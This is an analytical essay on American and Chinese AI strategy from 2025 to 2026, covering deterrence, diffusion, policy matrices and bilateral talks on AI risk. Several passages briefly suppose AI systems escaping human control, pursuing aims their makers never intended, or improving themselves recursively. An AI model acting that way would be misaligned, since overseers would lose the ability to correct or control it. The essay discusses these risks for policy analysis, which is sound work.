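- how close AI is to being so dangerous that the risks outweigh the benefits
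- whether people and advanced AI can live together in a stable way
- whether countries can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone could suppress AI programmes, at home or abroad, by controlling the technology

They also describe seven strategies, each of which fits different answers.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | Conditions that favour it |
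|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' programmes | One country can gain a decisive lead and keep it |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence in a consortium that includes China | Coexistence with AI is possible and rivals can cooperate |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, test models and get ready to recover from accidents | Coexistence is possible but needs better defences |
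| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification | Danger is close and countries can restrain themselves |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | Danger is close and suppression works |
| Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements protected against AI | Prevention has failed and coexistence is impossible |
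| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe | Slowing AI is more dangerous than developing it |

This form of deterrence is harsher than MAIM because the United States would stop its own frontier AI work and force everyone else to stop, destroying their projects if necessary.

The Freedom of Action strategy consists of four kinds of investment. The government would fund AI safety and prepare society for disruption. It would develop ways to see who has large amounts of computing power and to verify agreements. It would also reform the national security agencies, and give citizens, companies and officials better information and emergency plans. Clark, whose own company builds some of the most capable AI systems, thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration, which he compares to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

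Some of these options conflict, though keeping them all open is appealing when experts disagree. If the United States develops the means to destroy Chinese AI projects, China will be less willing to join a consortium. Building fortified datacentres in secret would help with dominance but make a verified halt harder. Waiting also removes options, because a moratorium becomes harder to enforce as more countries acquire the chips and knowledge. Freedom of Action therefore works best if the evidence arrives before a choice has to be made, which might not happen in a sudden intelligence recursion.

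Verification may also be too difficult for the strategy to work. In the 2025 collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military and civilian uses often look identical and inspecting them closely enough to tell them apart would expose a country's military and commercial secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join because members would get government contracts and non-members would lose access to valuable markets. A cartel could help stop one side from mistaking a commercial datacentre for a weapons project. It would be less help in halting superintelligence, since an AI that designs its own successors is dangerous whether an army or a company owns it.

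### Planning without a date

The think tanks differ in how openly they predict AGI. Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) gave a date in its AGI memo of January 2025. Readers can later check a dated prediction, and those who think it is wrong know which conclusions to discard. For its account of the competition, SCSP drew on China's national AI plan of 2017, material from two Beijing research institutes and energy data for both countries.

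In *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published in August 2026, Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI arrives and doesn't try to forecast when. He sets out a framework for explaining how Washington or Beijing might then gain or lose power. He writes that people have paid immense attention to whether AGI is possible but much less to how it would affect competition between the two countries.

It makes sense to plan this way, and governments do it all the time. An army can prepare for an invasion without predicting one. Preparation is worthwhile when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of the event. If backup communications cost $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a crisis like the one in the Robot Insurgency exercise, they are worth buying when the chance of such a crisis is above 1 percent. They would also be useful after an ordinary cyberattack.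 Someone who thinks AGI is probably decades away could still support most of what the players in that exercise asked for.

The planners do make predictions elsewhere, however. RAND set its exercises 12 to 18 months ahead because AI was improving quickly. The researchers wanted to explore a possible crisis and didn't claim that one was due, but a player who spends two hours on a scenario in which AGI arrives next year may leave thinking it more likely. RAND has now run hundreds of such simulations for policymakers, business leaders and others, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. Chorev and Predd make a forecast, though an undated one, when they write that some ideas that seem unnecessary today "will seem urgent and self-evident with the benefit of hindsight".

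The strongest assumptions are in the mathematical models. In the basic game by Abraham and colleagues, exactly one country is certain to build AGI, and they define AGI as a sharp break from existing AI with much larger rewards. These are reasonable simplifications for studying a race, but Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first would be so decisive, and Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps. Anyone who agrees with them has grounds to reject the game without examining its payoffs. The version with many rounds at least makes its forecast explicit as *p*, an estimate of how soon AGI will come, and the case for restraint depends on that estimate.

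A commentary in The Dispatch (2025), which CNAS also published on its website, recommends starting from humility, because nobody knows whether AGI is possible or what it would do. That humility is much harder to reconcile with measures that could cause a disaster than with cheap precautions. Stokes, who once worked in the White House, said at an online event that the United States should prepare for extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI, including espionage and military strikes on Chinese datacentres. He wanted the Pentagon and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such measures. A strike on a nuclear power could kill millions of people if the war spread, so a small probability of AGI could not justify one. The planners had hoped to avoid forecasting how close China was to AGI and whether its AGI would be decisive, but officials would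 have to judge both before recommending a strike.

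## Between racing to superintelligence and spreading AI, 2025 to 2026

The think tanks could plan for AGI without deciding how soon it would come, but a government can't put off that decision for long, because money and attention that go into reaching superintelligence aren't available for using existing AI. From May 2025 to the middle of 2026, several former officials argued that the United States was paying too little attention to putting existing AI to use. They wrote about power stations, factories and exports, and some rejected the idea of a race with a winner. Superintelligence returned to the centre of the debate in the autumn of 2026, after AI had begun to speed up AI research.

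### Schmidt's two op-eds

In May 2025, two months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Schmidt and Xu wrote in the New York Times that China was pulling ahead in applied technology. In August, they argued in the same newspaper that Silicon Valley should stop obsessing over superhuman AI, because American companies might neglect what AI could already do while China put it to use.

As advice to Washington, the op-eds and the March paper are compatible. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to deter states from racing to superintelligence, but a state that isn't racing still has to compete in other ways. Their paper also recommended making more drones and chips at home. The United States could, without contradiction, threaten any country that starts an intelligence recursion, forgo one itself, and put its effort into getting present-day AI into hospitals and factories.

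The paper and the August op-ed are harder to reconcile as descriptions of the world. According to the paper's abstract, AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence. Five months later, Schmidt cited a survey in which most respondents doubted that current approaches would lead even to AGI. Researchers could believe both if they expected better methods, but the abstract conveys an urgency that the op-ed discourages.

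The two accounts of China also differ. MAIM works only if Beijing watches American laboratories closely and is ready to sabotage them. The op-eds describe a China with other priorities, and the May one recalls that Chinese leaders didn't seem to grasp in 2023 what AI could do. A government with little interest in building superintelligence may still fear a rival's. But to sabotage that rival's work, it would need spies and cyberweapons aimed at the leading American laboratories, and spreading AI among its own factories wouldn't provide them.

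For Schmidt the op-eds were partly a return to his commission's view of 2021, that the advantage would go to whoever applied AI first.

### Why the emphasis moved

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who covers AI, recalls that the forecast time to AGI shortened early in 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then lengthened in the second half of the year until it was longer than before the release. Even the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, moved back in January 2026. The revised forecast puts autonomous coding by AI in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence at about 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*.

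This can't be the whole explanation, because Schmidt and Xu's first op-ed came out in May, before the mood turned. DeepSeek's success that January had already shown that an American lead in models might last only months. If a rival can match each new model so soon, a government gets more from using models well than from having the best one first.

Kahl and Mitre's version of this argument relies on China staying close behind, not on any date for AGI. RAND calls this kind of contest a "diffusion marathon". The argument would weaken if the leading laboratories automated their research and the gap with China began to grow.

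Diffusion may also have appealed to former officials because governments know how to promote it. They can license power plants, issue visas and buy software, but have much less influence over whether a laboratory discovers a better way to train a model.

### The bargain between government and AI companies

*The AI Grand Bargain*, in the November/December 2025 issue of Foreign Affairs, is about what government could do for AI companies and what it should ask in return. Buchanan and Collins think that leaving AI to private firms has worked well so far. Governments had to pay for nuclear weapons and space flight because neither had an immediate commercial use, whereas AI had customers early and investors have funded it on a scale that once required a state. But the companies now need more electricity, foreign scientists and protection from spies than they can get without government help.

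The argument about electricity starts from an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, roughly what Argentina uses. The United States added almost no net power between 2005 and 2020, while China now produces more than twice as much electricity as America does and has installed over 90 gigawatts of clean capacity in some months. If American companies can't get power at home, they may build in the Gulf states, where a displeased host government could shut down their facilities.

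The comparison somewhat overstates China's advantage, since solar and wind plants usually run far below capacity and datacentres run day and night. If the new Chinese plants averaged a fifth of their capacity, the 90 gigawatts built in a single month would supply about 18 gigawatts, which is still more than a third of the American requirement.

On immigration, Buchanan and Collins cite a Georgetown University study of research from 2010 to 2021, which found that 70 percent of the top AI researchers in the United States were born abroad. They think the second Trump administration is driving such people away, for example with its plan for a $100,000 fee on skilled-worker visa applications. On espionage, they want the government to warn companies about foreign hacking, help them vet staff and advise them on security. They worry about the theft of model weights and also of algorithmic tricks,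 which are especially valuable to China because it is short of chips.

In return, companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use their best models and would teach officials how the technology works. Officials who understood AI could also make better decisions about its dangers, such as whether to restrict a model if a single user could make a deadly pathogen with it.

The government's side of this bargain includes things a firm can measure, such as a new power line. The companies' side is much less specific, since "hands-on guidance" for the Pentagon could mean almost anything. Buchanan and Collins try to persuade executives by recalling that Ford profited from building bombers in the Second World War. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 suggests that profit may not determine what a company will let the military do with its product.

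The bargain does not fit either side of the argument about racing. It would help American companies stay ahead at the frontier and help the government use what they make. It conflicts with MAIM over espionage, because MAIM depends on rivals being able to reach one another's projects, while Buchanan and Collins want the government to help keep Chinese spies out.

### Eight possible worlds

In their January 2026 essay, Sullivan and Feldman try to identify what people in this debate are assuming. Those who want to invest heavily in frontier AI usually expect breakthroughs to build on one another and to be hard to copy, while those who want to spread American systems abroad often expect the opposite. Sullivan and Feldman think both groups should state these assumptions, and their three questions are meant to get them to do so.

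The first question is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged". "Bounded" means progress hits limits, at least for a long while. "Jagged" means AI is superb at some things, such as mathematics, and poor at others, such as judgement.

They then ask how hard it is to catch up. A rival could steal a model's weights, find clever ways to train on older chips, or use distillation, in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. But if the lead comes from hardware, data and experience, copying the software won't be enough.

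The last question is whether China is racing for the frontier. It might instead be focusing on adoption and releasing an occasional large model partly to push the United States to spend on the frontier.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Perhaps a national crash programme, with the tightest possible export controls |
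| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Guard the lead, slow down for safety and share access with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and prepare society for attacks |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Hold back, or use a brief lead to build defences |
| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Long-term industrial policy and fast adoption |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Use a comfortable lead to work on safety and shared prosperity |
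| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad as quickly as possible |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on price and deployment, mostly with open models |

World One is the most dangerous. The US government might have to mobilise public money and use emergency powers over industry, with secrecy more typical of military programmes. It would have to choose between one national project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might reach superintelligence sooner. If America got there first, it would also have to decide whether to stop others from doing the same. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the two countries might agree to slow down while they built better safeguards, but expect the agreement to be fragile because each country would gain so much by breaking it.

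In World Seven, much of this advice is reversed. Secrecy achieves little when everyone can copy, so the United States might do better to give away or widely license safe versions of its systems. Other countries would then be less likely to depend on Chinese ones. The Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, would help pay for datacentres and networks abroad. The United States would still have to keep up at the frontier, because a racing China could otherwise gain an advantage in cyberattacks or intelligence.

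In World Three, superintelligence is achievable and easy to copy, so the main task is to survive what others do with it. The government would strengthen its networks, power supply and defences against engineered diseases. Many AI companies would fail because investors wouldn't pay for a breakthrough that competitors could soon reproduce. An agreement with China would be hard to enforce but more feasible than in World One, since both governments would fear terrorists getting the same technology.

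The case for export controls, for example, depends on the answers. In World One, Washington would tighten them as far as it could. In World Three, their value would depend on why copying was easy. If China had developed its own alternative to American hardware, the controls would be almost useless, but if it was relying on theft or distillation, they would still delay China. In World Seven, they could do harm by hindering American exports while China copied the technology anyway.

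Sullivan and Feldman list priorities that make sense in most of the worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, the spread of American systems abroad, and alliances. Buchanan and Collins wanted much of this too, and some of it appears in the competitiveness section of *Superintelligence Strategy*. People who disagree about superintelligence can therefore still agree on many of the things the government should fund.

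But the companies may not cooperate. Many leading laboratories are betting on superintelligence and spending on huge training runs instead of safe deployment or wide adoption. The government doesn't own them and can't set their targets, so it has to influence them through research grants, permits, purchases and export controls. The export controls already act as a hidden subsidy to the laboratories by holding back their strongest competitors.

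### What the matrix leaves out

Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to pick the most likely world as a base case, test each proposal against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. They want intelligence agencies to watch for signs of movement and update the odds. But they give no odds themselves, and the policies conflict most in the cases where odds matter, such as the choice between running a secret crash programme and giving away the results.

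The odds of the eight worlds are also hard to work out because the three answers affect one another. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of being attainable, and that there is a 50 percent chance it is hard to copy and a 50 percent chance China races to build it. If the three were independent, World One and World Two would each have a probability of 7.5 percent. But the essay says that China would probably start racing "overnight" if America reached superintelligence. If attainable superintelligence makes a Chinese race 90 percent likely, World One rises to 13.5 percent and World Two falls to 1.5 percent.

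That difference could change a policy decision. Suppose a crash programme gains 100 in World One and loses 10 in every other world. Its expected value is positive when the probability of World One is above 10/110, or about 9 percent. Someone who treated the questions as separate would reject the programme, while someone who allowed for the connection between them would start it.

A secret American mobilisation might itself affect whether Beijing races. If Beijing was not already racing, the mobilisation would give it a strong reason to start, and Washington would have turned World Two into World One by trying to insure against World One. Sullivan and Feldman acknowledge that American choices can shape the future, "at least on the margins", and give export controls as an example. The effect on China's behaviour could be much larger. The problem therefore resembles the games that RAND's researchers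 studied, in which each side responds to the other.

Another weakness is that the first question treats "jagged" and "bounded" as a single condition, although AI could be jagged without being bounded. A system with poor judgement could still be excellent at AI research and improve its successors. Its owner would then be in something like World One, even though the AI failed at tasks most adults find easy.

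The matrix also has no question about safety. If it became clear that superintelligence was within reach, Sullivan and Feldman would add a question about whether it is beneficial or dangerous, but by then there might be little time to answer it. RAND's Freedom of Action strategy, as Clark summarises it, starts with that question.

The exercise is still useful for showing why two people disagree. Kahl's argument depends on catching up being fairly easy, while MAIM's supporters assume that superintelligence would make it very hard. An official who noticed this could look for evidence on how fast China reproduces American models instead of arguing about chips.

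### Sullivan's contest without an end

In his next essay, *The Tech High Ground* (*Foreign Affairs*, May/June 2026), Sullivan breaks his own rule about hidden assumptions by writing flatly that the contest with China "has no end date". He thinks Americans have been racing to make discoveries while China concentrates on production, scale and control of the materials and parts that everyone else needs. China makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries, for example, and moved ahead in battery design after capturing the supply chain.

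He wants the United States to hold four kinds of high ground, by which he means lasting structural advantages:

- an industrial base that can both invent advanced technology and make it in quantity
- armed forces that adopt new technology fast enough to deter a war over Taiwan
- American digital systems and standards in wide use abroad
- a relationship with China stable enough to prevent a race to the bottom on safety

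AI is one of several technologies in Sullivan's plan, along with biotechnology and clean energy. He proposes a mobilisation like the one that produced Covid vaccines, but for batteries, drones and factory robots. Following the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, he argues that a country becomes more productive only when it adopts inventions widely, which the Soviet Union failed to do. He would keep tight controls on advanced chips, and he argues that safety standards speed up adoption because people hesitate to use systems they don't trust.

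The essay never mentions superintelligence. Yet in World One, according to Sullivan's earlier account, one country might gain an advantage that nobody could overcome, and the contest would then have an end date. He may have chosen a bounded world as his base case. The chip controls and the emphasis on talking to China would provide some protection if he was wrong, but he doesn't say that he has made such a choice.

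A more practical objection is that he wants everything at once. He says his agenda includes the goals of every party and faction. That may be good politics, but it is little help to an official who can carry out only half of it. The matrix at least required its users to say which policies they would drop if the world turned out differently.

### Superintelligence returns

The case for diffusion still had prominent supporters in July 2026, when *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, carried an interview with Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow there. He thought the race might depend less on who built the smartest model than on which country put AI to work across its economy. He also described a trilemma in which Washington was trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation going, but each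 aim interfered with the others.

By then the evidence about AI progress was moving the other way. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) summarises it from a sceptic's position. The evaluation group METR measures how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. METR also found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

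The findings about research speed matter most, because AI that speeds up AI research is an early form of the feedback that Hendrycks and colleagues warned about. A brilliant proof could come from jagged AI that never transforms more than a few fields. Still, a doubling is far short of the tenfold speed-up they described, and humans still work in these laboratories.

Journalists who cover government and defence took up the subject in September. *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, said that self-improving AI seemed ever closer and quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity". The same month, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other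 companies. On 19 November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research and could create a runaway loop. In January, the *AI 2027* forecast for its arrival had been 2034.

Opinion had swung back within a year, which is a reason to be careful with the new dates too. But the swing of late 2026 is based at least partly on evidence. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that most people, including him, had expected slower progress than occurred.

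Former officials changed their emphasis less than forecasters did. Nextgov/FCW's *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026) reports on current and former officials' fear of losing control of AI, but a person can believe this danger is real without expecting it soon.

Sullivan spoke at Harvard on 5 October with Ylli Bajraktari, who had led the staff of Schmidt's AI commission and now runs SCSP. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), Sullivan put the American lead at the frontier at about six months. He said that "perhaps the most important race of them all" was avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. He had made the same point in the spring, but at Harvard he talked mainly about the frontier, and he didn't think China was ready for an agreement to slow development there.

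Whether six months is a long lead depends on how fast AI is improving, so the questions in his matrix also overlap here. If both countries work at twice the old pace, close to what METR measured at Anthropic, a six-month delay leaves the rival behind by as much progress as used to take a year, and it would be far more if AI were recursively improving itself. Catching up could therefore go from easy to hard even if the lead stayed at six months.

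Sullivan credited the American lead mostly to chips. China makes only about 4 percent as many as Nvidia, he said, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 percent. If those figures measure the same thing, China obtains about nine tenths of its advanced computing power by getting around export controls. In that case, better enforcement could do more to preserve the lead than new restrictions.

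Bajraktari called the race increasingly "neck and neck" and talked mostly about diffusion. According to The Harvard Crimson, he thinks China is doing with open AI models what it did with 5G, drones and solar panels, which was to build the technology at home and sell it cheaply everywhere. He wants the United States and its allies to offer a common set of technologies instead. That response would have been natural in World Seven, and he was still recommending it in a month when many others were talking about World One.

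The word "superintelligence" no longer made clear what people in Washington meant. In September, President Trump adopted it as his new term for AI in general, according to Defense One's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026). *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that by November the federal government was using "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", although some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. Even Hegseth's planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which is supposed to draw on "super intelligence", is mainly an effort to spread the use of AI.

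Williams thinks a reasonable sceptic can still doubt how fast and how far AI will advance, because extraordinary predictions are usually wrong, and self-improvement may be slower, and superintelligence patchier, than enthusiasts expect. But he concedes that the best sceptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, and that none is conclusive. Governments therefore have a strong case for spreading useful AI now, but a weaker one for assuming, as Sullivan did in the spring, that the contest will never produce a decisive lead.

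## Chinese former officials and proposals for restraint, 2020 to 2026

Sullivan's doubt that China was ready to slow AI development is one American's view. Chinese writers, including two former officials, have published their own proposals for restraint. Fu Ying was vice foreign minister and ambassador to Britain, and Zhou Bo is a retired senior colonel. Both write mainly about weapons, nuclear decisions and relations with the United States, and neither predicts when AGI will arrive.

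### Fu Ying and John Allen, 2020

In October 2019 Fu began a series of talks with Americans on military AI. The talks were "track two", meaning that the participants didn't represent their governments. Her counterpart was John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's forces in Afghanistan and was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Brookings, two foundations and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu chaired, organised three day-long meetings, in Beijing, in Munich and, once the pandemic had stopped travel, online. The participants kept the findings confidential until December 2020, when Fu and Allen (2020) each gave an account in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*.

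Fu thinks a global ban on autonomous weapons would take too long to negotiate, and that armed forces will adopt AI anyway. She would rather hold AI weapons to existing international law, which requires armies to spare civilians and keep force in proportion to the threat. She worries that a flawed weapon might hit more than its user intended and widen a war, or that a rival could contaminate a system's training data, so that false reconnaissance leads commanders to move forces. She also fears that machines will make a crisis worse because they lack common sense and cannot explain their decisions.

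The Chinese participants proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, so that governments could agree on the human role at each level. This would at least give negotiators a shared vocabulary. But Fu doesn't define the levels or say which she would forbid, and inspectors would find a weapon's level as hard to verify as Schmidt's commission expected a ban to be.

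Both teams agreed that AI weapons should obey the laws of war and operate under appropriate human control, and that the talks should continue. They made less progress on harder questions. They discussed whether to put some targets off limits to AI weapons, or even to create "AI-free zones", but neither essay names a target or region that both sides would spare. They also discussed whether states should agree not to corrupt the data used to train one another's weapons. Allen was thinking of attacks that make a machine mistake civilian targets for military ones, but a broad version of the agreement would also forbid some of the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on.

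Neither author mentions AGI or American chip controls. Allen argues for acting quickly because armed forces will be less willing to give up AI once they have paid for it and built their plans around it. By 2026, when American forces were using AI to rank targets in Iran, much of the opportunity to act before that happened had gone.

### Fu in Paris, 2025

By February 2025 Fu was talking about AI in general as well as weapons. At an event alongside the Paris AI Action Summit, she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on AI's dangers. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" document, about 400 pages in Chinese, and said she hadn't finished it.

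She separated the risks of using AI, in areas such as finance and healthcare, from the risks of developing it. On development, she said that China pays close attention to international discussions about AGI and that its scientists broadly agree with their foreign colleagues about safety, according to *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (Center for International Security and Strategy, 2025). In these comments, she did not say whether she expects AGI soon, or at all.

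Fu also cited geopolitics as a risk. She recalled telling Kissinger and Schmidt at a round table in Beijing in 2019 that people could keep AI under control if America and China worked together, but that machines would be more likely to get the upper hand if countries used AI against one another. The South China Morning Post quotes her more bluntly as saying that "the probability of the machine winning will be high".

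Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think that rivalry makes a loss of control more likely, but they would restrain that rivalry with threats, while Fu wants cooperation. Her proposals are vague about what the cooperating countries would do and include no rule for when a laboratory should stop. She mentions shared standards for testing AI and contact between scientists, and says that China's AI Safety and Development Network, which has government support, does the job of the safety institutes in other countries.

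She blames the poor prospects for cooperation on American efforts to block China's technological progress, without singling out chips. In her view, American companies lead in the "virtual world" of frontier models and China leads in applying AI to the real one, and these strengths would ideally complement each other. Schmidt and Xu drew a similar contrast three months later to warn that America was falling behind. Fu had already repeated her case in a newspaper essay of 21 February 2025, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), where she complains that some countries are trying to shut down platforms for collaboration.

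Her defence of open-source AI is more contentious. She argued that outsiders can find and fix the flaws in an open model, and that the secrecy of some large companies is a greater worry. Bengio agreed that openness helps people find flaws but warned that bad actors could misuse open models. Openness also suited Chinese companies, since DeepSeek had released R1 the month before. Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists should be the easiest kind of cooperation, but openness conflicts with it because no government can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

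### Zhou Bo and the Tsinghua centre

Zhou worked in the Chinese defence ministry's foreign affairs office and as a defence attaché, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhou Bo*, and is now a senior fellow at CISS. In an interview apparently given in April 2024, he said that AI could play a key role in future conflicts, and that China and the United States should keep it out of key military areas, including nuclear weapons. He wanted their armed forces to discuss this. He also called on nuclear states to work towards a shared promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The centre's summary, *China Forum Expert Zhou Bo Talks to SCMP*, includes nothing from him on AGI or chip controls.

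Keeping AI out of nuclear weapons altogether is stricter than keeping a human in charge of the launch. Zhou's wording seems to rule out using AI even for early warning or communications while a person still makes the decision. Another essay from his centre calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and recommends that the two countries look for red lines both can accept (Center for International Security and Strategy). This second position is easier to negotiate but leaves open how much a president could come to depend on a machine's warning.

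The centre's most detailed recent proposals come from its deputy director, Xiao Qian, a scholar rather than a former official. In September 2026, she noted in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) that the heads of the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek and Z.ai had begun to discuss AGI in public, as their American counterparts had. She gives no date for AGI herself. She worries mainly about misuse by terrorists and criminals, failures of advanced systems, and social effects such as lost jobs and harm to children.

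Some of her proposals revive the idea of off-limits targets but apply it to hacking instead of weapons. The two governments could name categories of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. They could also compare how they test models before release. She is especially concerned that one country might mistake an AI malfunction for an attack and retaliate before anyone worked out what had happened. She therefore suggests that each side designate emergency contacts, who could later become part of a fuller crisis system.

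Xiao criticises American sanctions and export controls, but her immediate request is only that Washington and Beijing not impose new restrictions just before a round of talks. She also writes that Beijing has not published a clear agenda for the talks, and so has let the United States shape much of the discussion.

### The Biden-Xi statement and Sullivan's appeal

The first official agreement came out of talks in 2024. American and Chinese diplomats and specialists met in Geneva that May to discuss AI risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the White House and the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China treated the meeting largely as a way to steady the whole relationship,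 like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk.

In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He explains that Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals for reducing risk, and that Beijing had to differ openly with Moscow, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

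The statement is more meaningful than its content suggests, because China accepted some diplomatic disadvantage in making it. However, the two presidents agreed on no inspections and set no limits on AI in the systems that detect an attack or advise on a response. Fu's 2020 worry about contaminated data applies here, since a leader could keep full control of the decision and still launch in response to a false warning.

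In his January 2026 essay, Sullivan urges the two governments to resume senior-level talks. He and the Chinese authors name many of the same dangers, including terrorist use of AI and accidental escalation by military systems. He also warns of a market crash set off by AI trading and, further ahead, a powerful AI pursuing aims its makers never intended. He doesn't say how close such an AI is, and notes that some people expect AI to take decades to spread while others expect superintelligence within a few years.

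Sullivan and Fu differ most over who is responsible for the rivalry. Sullivan cites China's export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need, as an example of how sharp the competition has become. He says he worked hard in office to preserve the American lead in AI but omits the chip controls that helped. Fu complains about American restrictions but doesn't mention any Chinese ones. Neither essay alone shows that each government was restricting something the other needed.

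Sullivan also explains more clearly than Fu why AI arms control is harder than nuclear arms control. Some of his reasons, such as the difficulty of counting algorithms and the role of private companies, are ones Kissinger and Allison gave. He values track-two talks but thinks they cannot replace talks between governments.

### How far these authors speak for Beijing

A sceptic would say that retired Chinese officials present government policy to foreigners in a friendlier voice. Xinhua, the state news agency, carried Fu's Paris remarks under the headline *Ex-Chinese diplomat: Cooperation only viable way to keep control of AI* (Xinhua, 2025). In calling for a no-first-use pledge, Zhou is asking other nuclear states to adopt what is already Chinese policy. Neither Fu nor Zhou criticises a Chinese weapons programme in these texts, whereas Buchanan and Collins attack the current American government's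 visa policy.

Calls for restraint can also be useful against a rival. In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said, much as Fu had, that all AI weapons must stay under human control. According to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026), he was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI.

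Meanwhile the Chinese military is adopting AI as fast as it can. RAND (2026) studied more than 100 articles from journals with military ties and describes AI integration as a top priority for Xi, meant to help China match or surpass the American armed forces by mid-century. The military regularly promises in its newspaper that human commanders will keep the final authority, but Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, thinks it may no longer be able to keep that promise.

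On a more charitable reading, retired officials are useful because a government can disown them. They can try out an idea with Americans, and serving officials can adopt it later if it goes well. The participants in Fu and Allen's talks endorsed human control of AI weapons four years before Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use. That sequence fits this reading but doesn't prove it, since Schmidt's commission had also asked for the nuclear commitment in 2021. The disagreement at CISS over AI in nuclear command, and Xiao's complaint about Beijing's missing agenda, are better evidence that these authors aren't just repeating an official position.

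The essays are a fair guide to what Beijing might be willing to sign, because former officials have good reason to stay within official policy, but they reveal little about what the Chinese military is building. They are also weak evidence of whether China's leaders fear an American superintelligence enough for MAIM to work, because a government that did fear it might well keep quiet.

### The talks in late 2026

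The Geneva channel ended when the administration changed in Washington. It restarted after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published that July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) advised both sides to limit the talks to shared technical dangers, leave out export controls, and send real experts along with senior officials.

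*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. This setting makes it harder to keep export controls out of the AI talks, because chips are an obvious thing to bargain over. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, used the meetings before that month's Washington summit to press for a channel for reporting AI incidents.

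The two presidents approved the channel at the summit. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xiao had suggested emergency contacts only three weeks earlier, though a "red telephone" for AI was already a common idea. Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. Until someone does, a government worried about looking weak could decide that its own accident didn't warrant using it.

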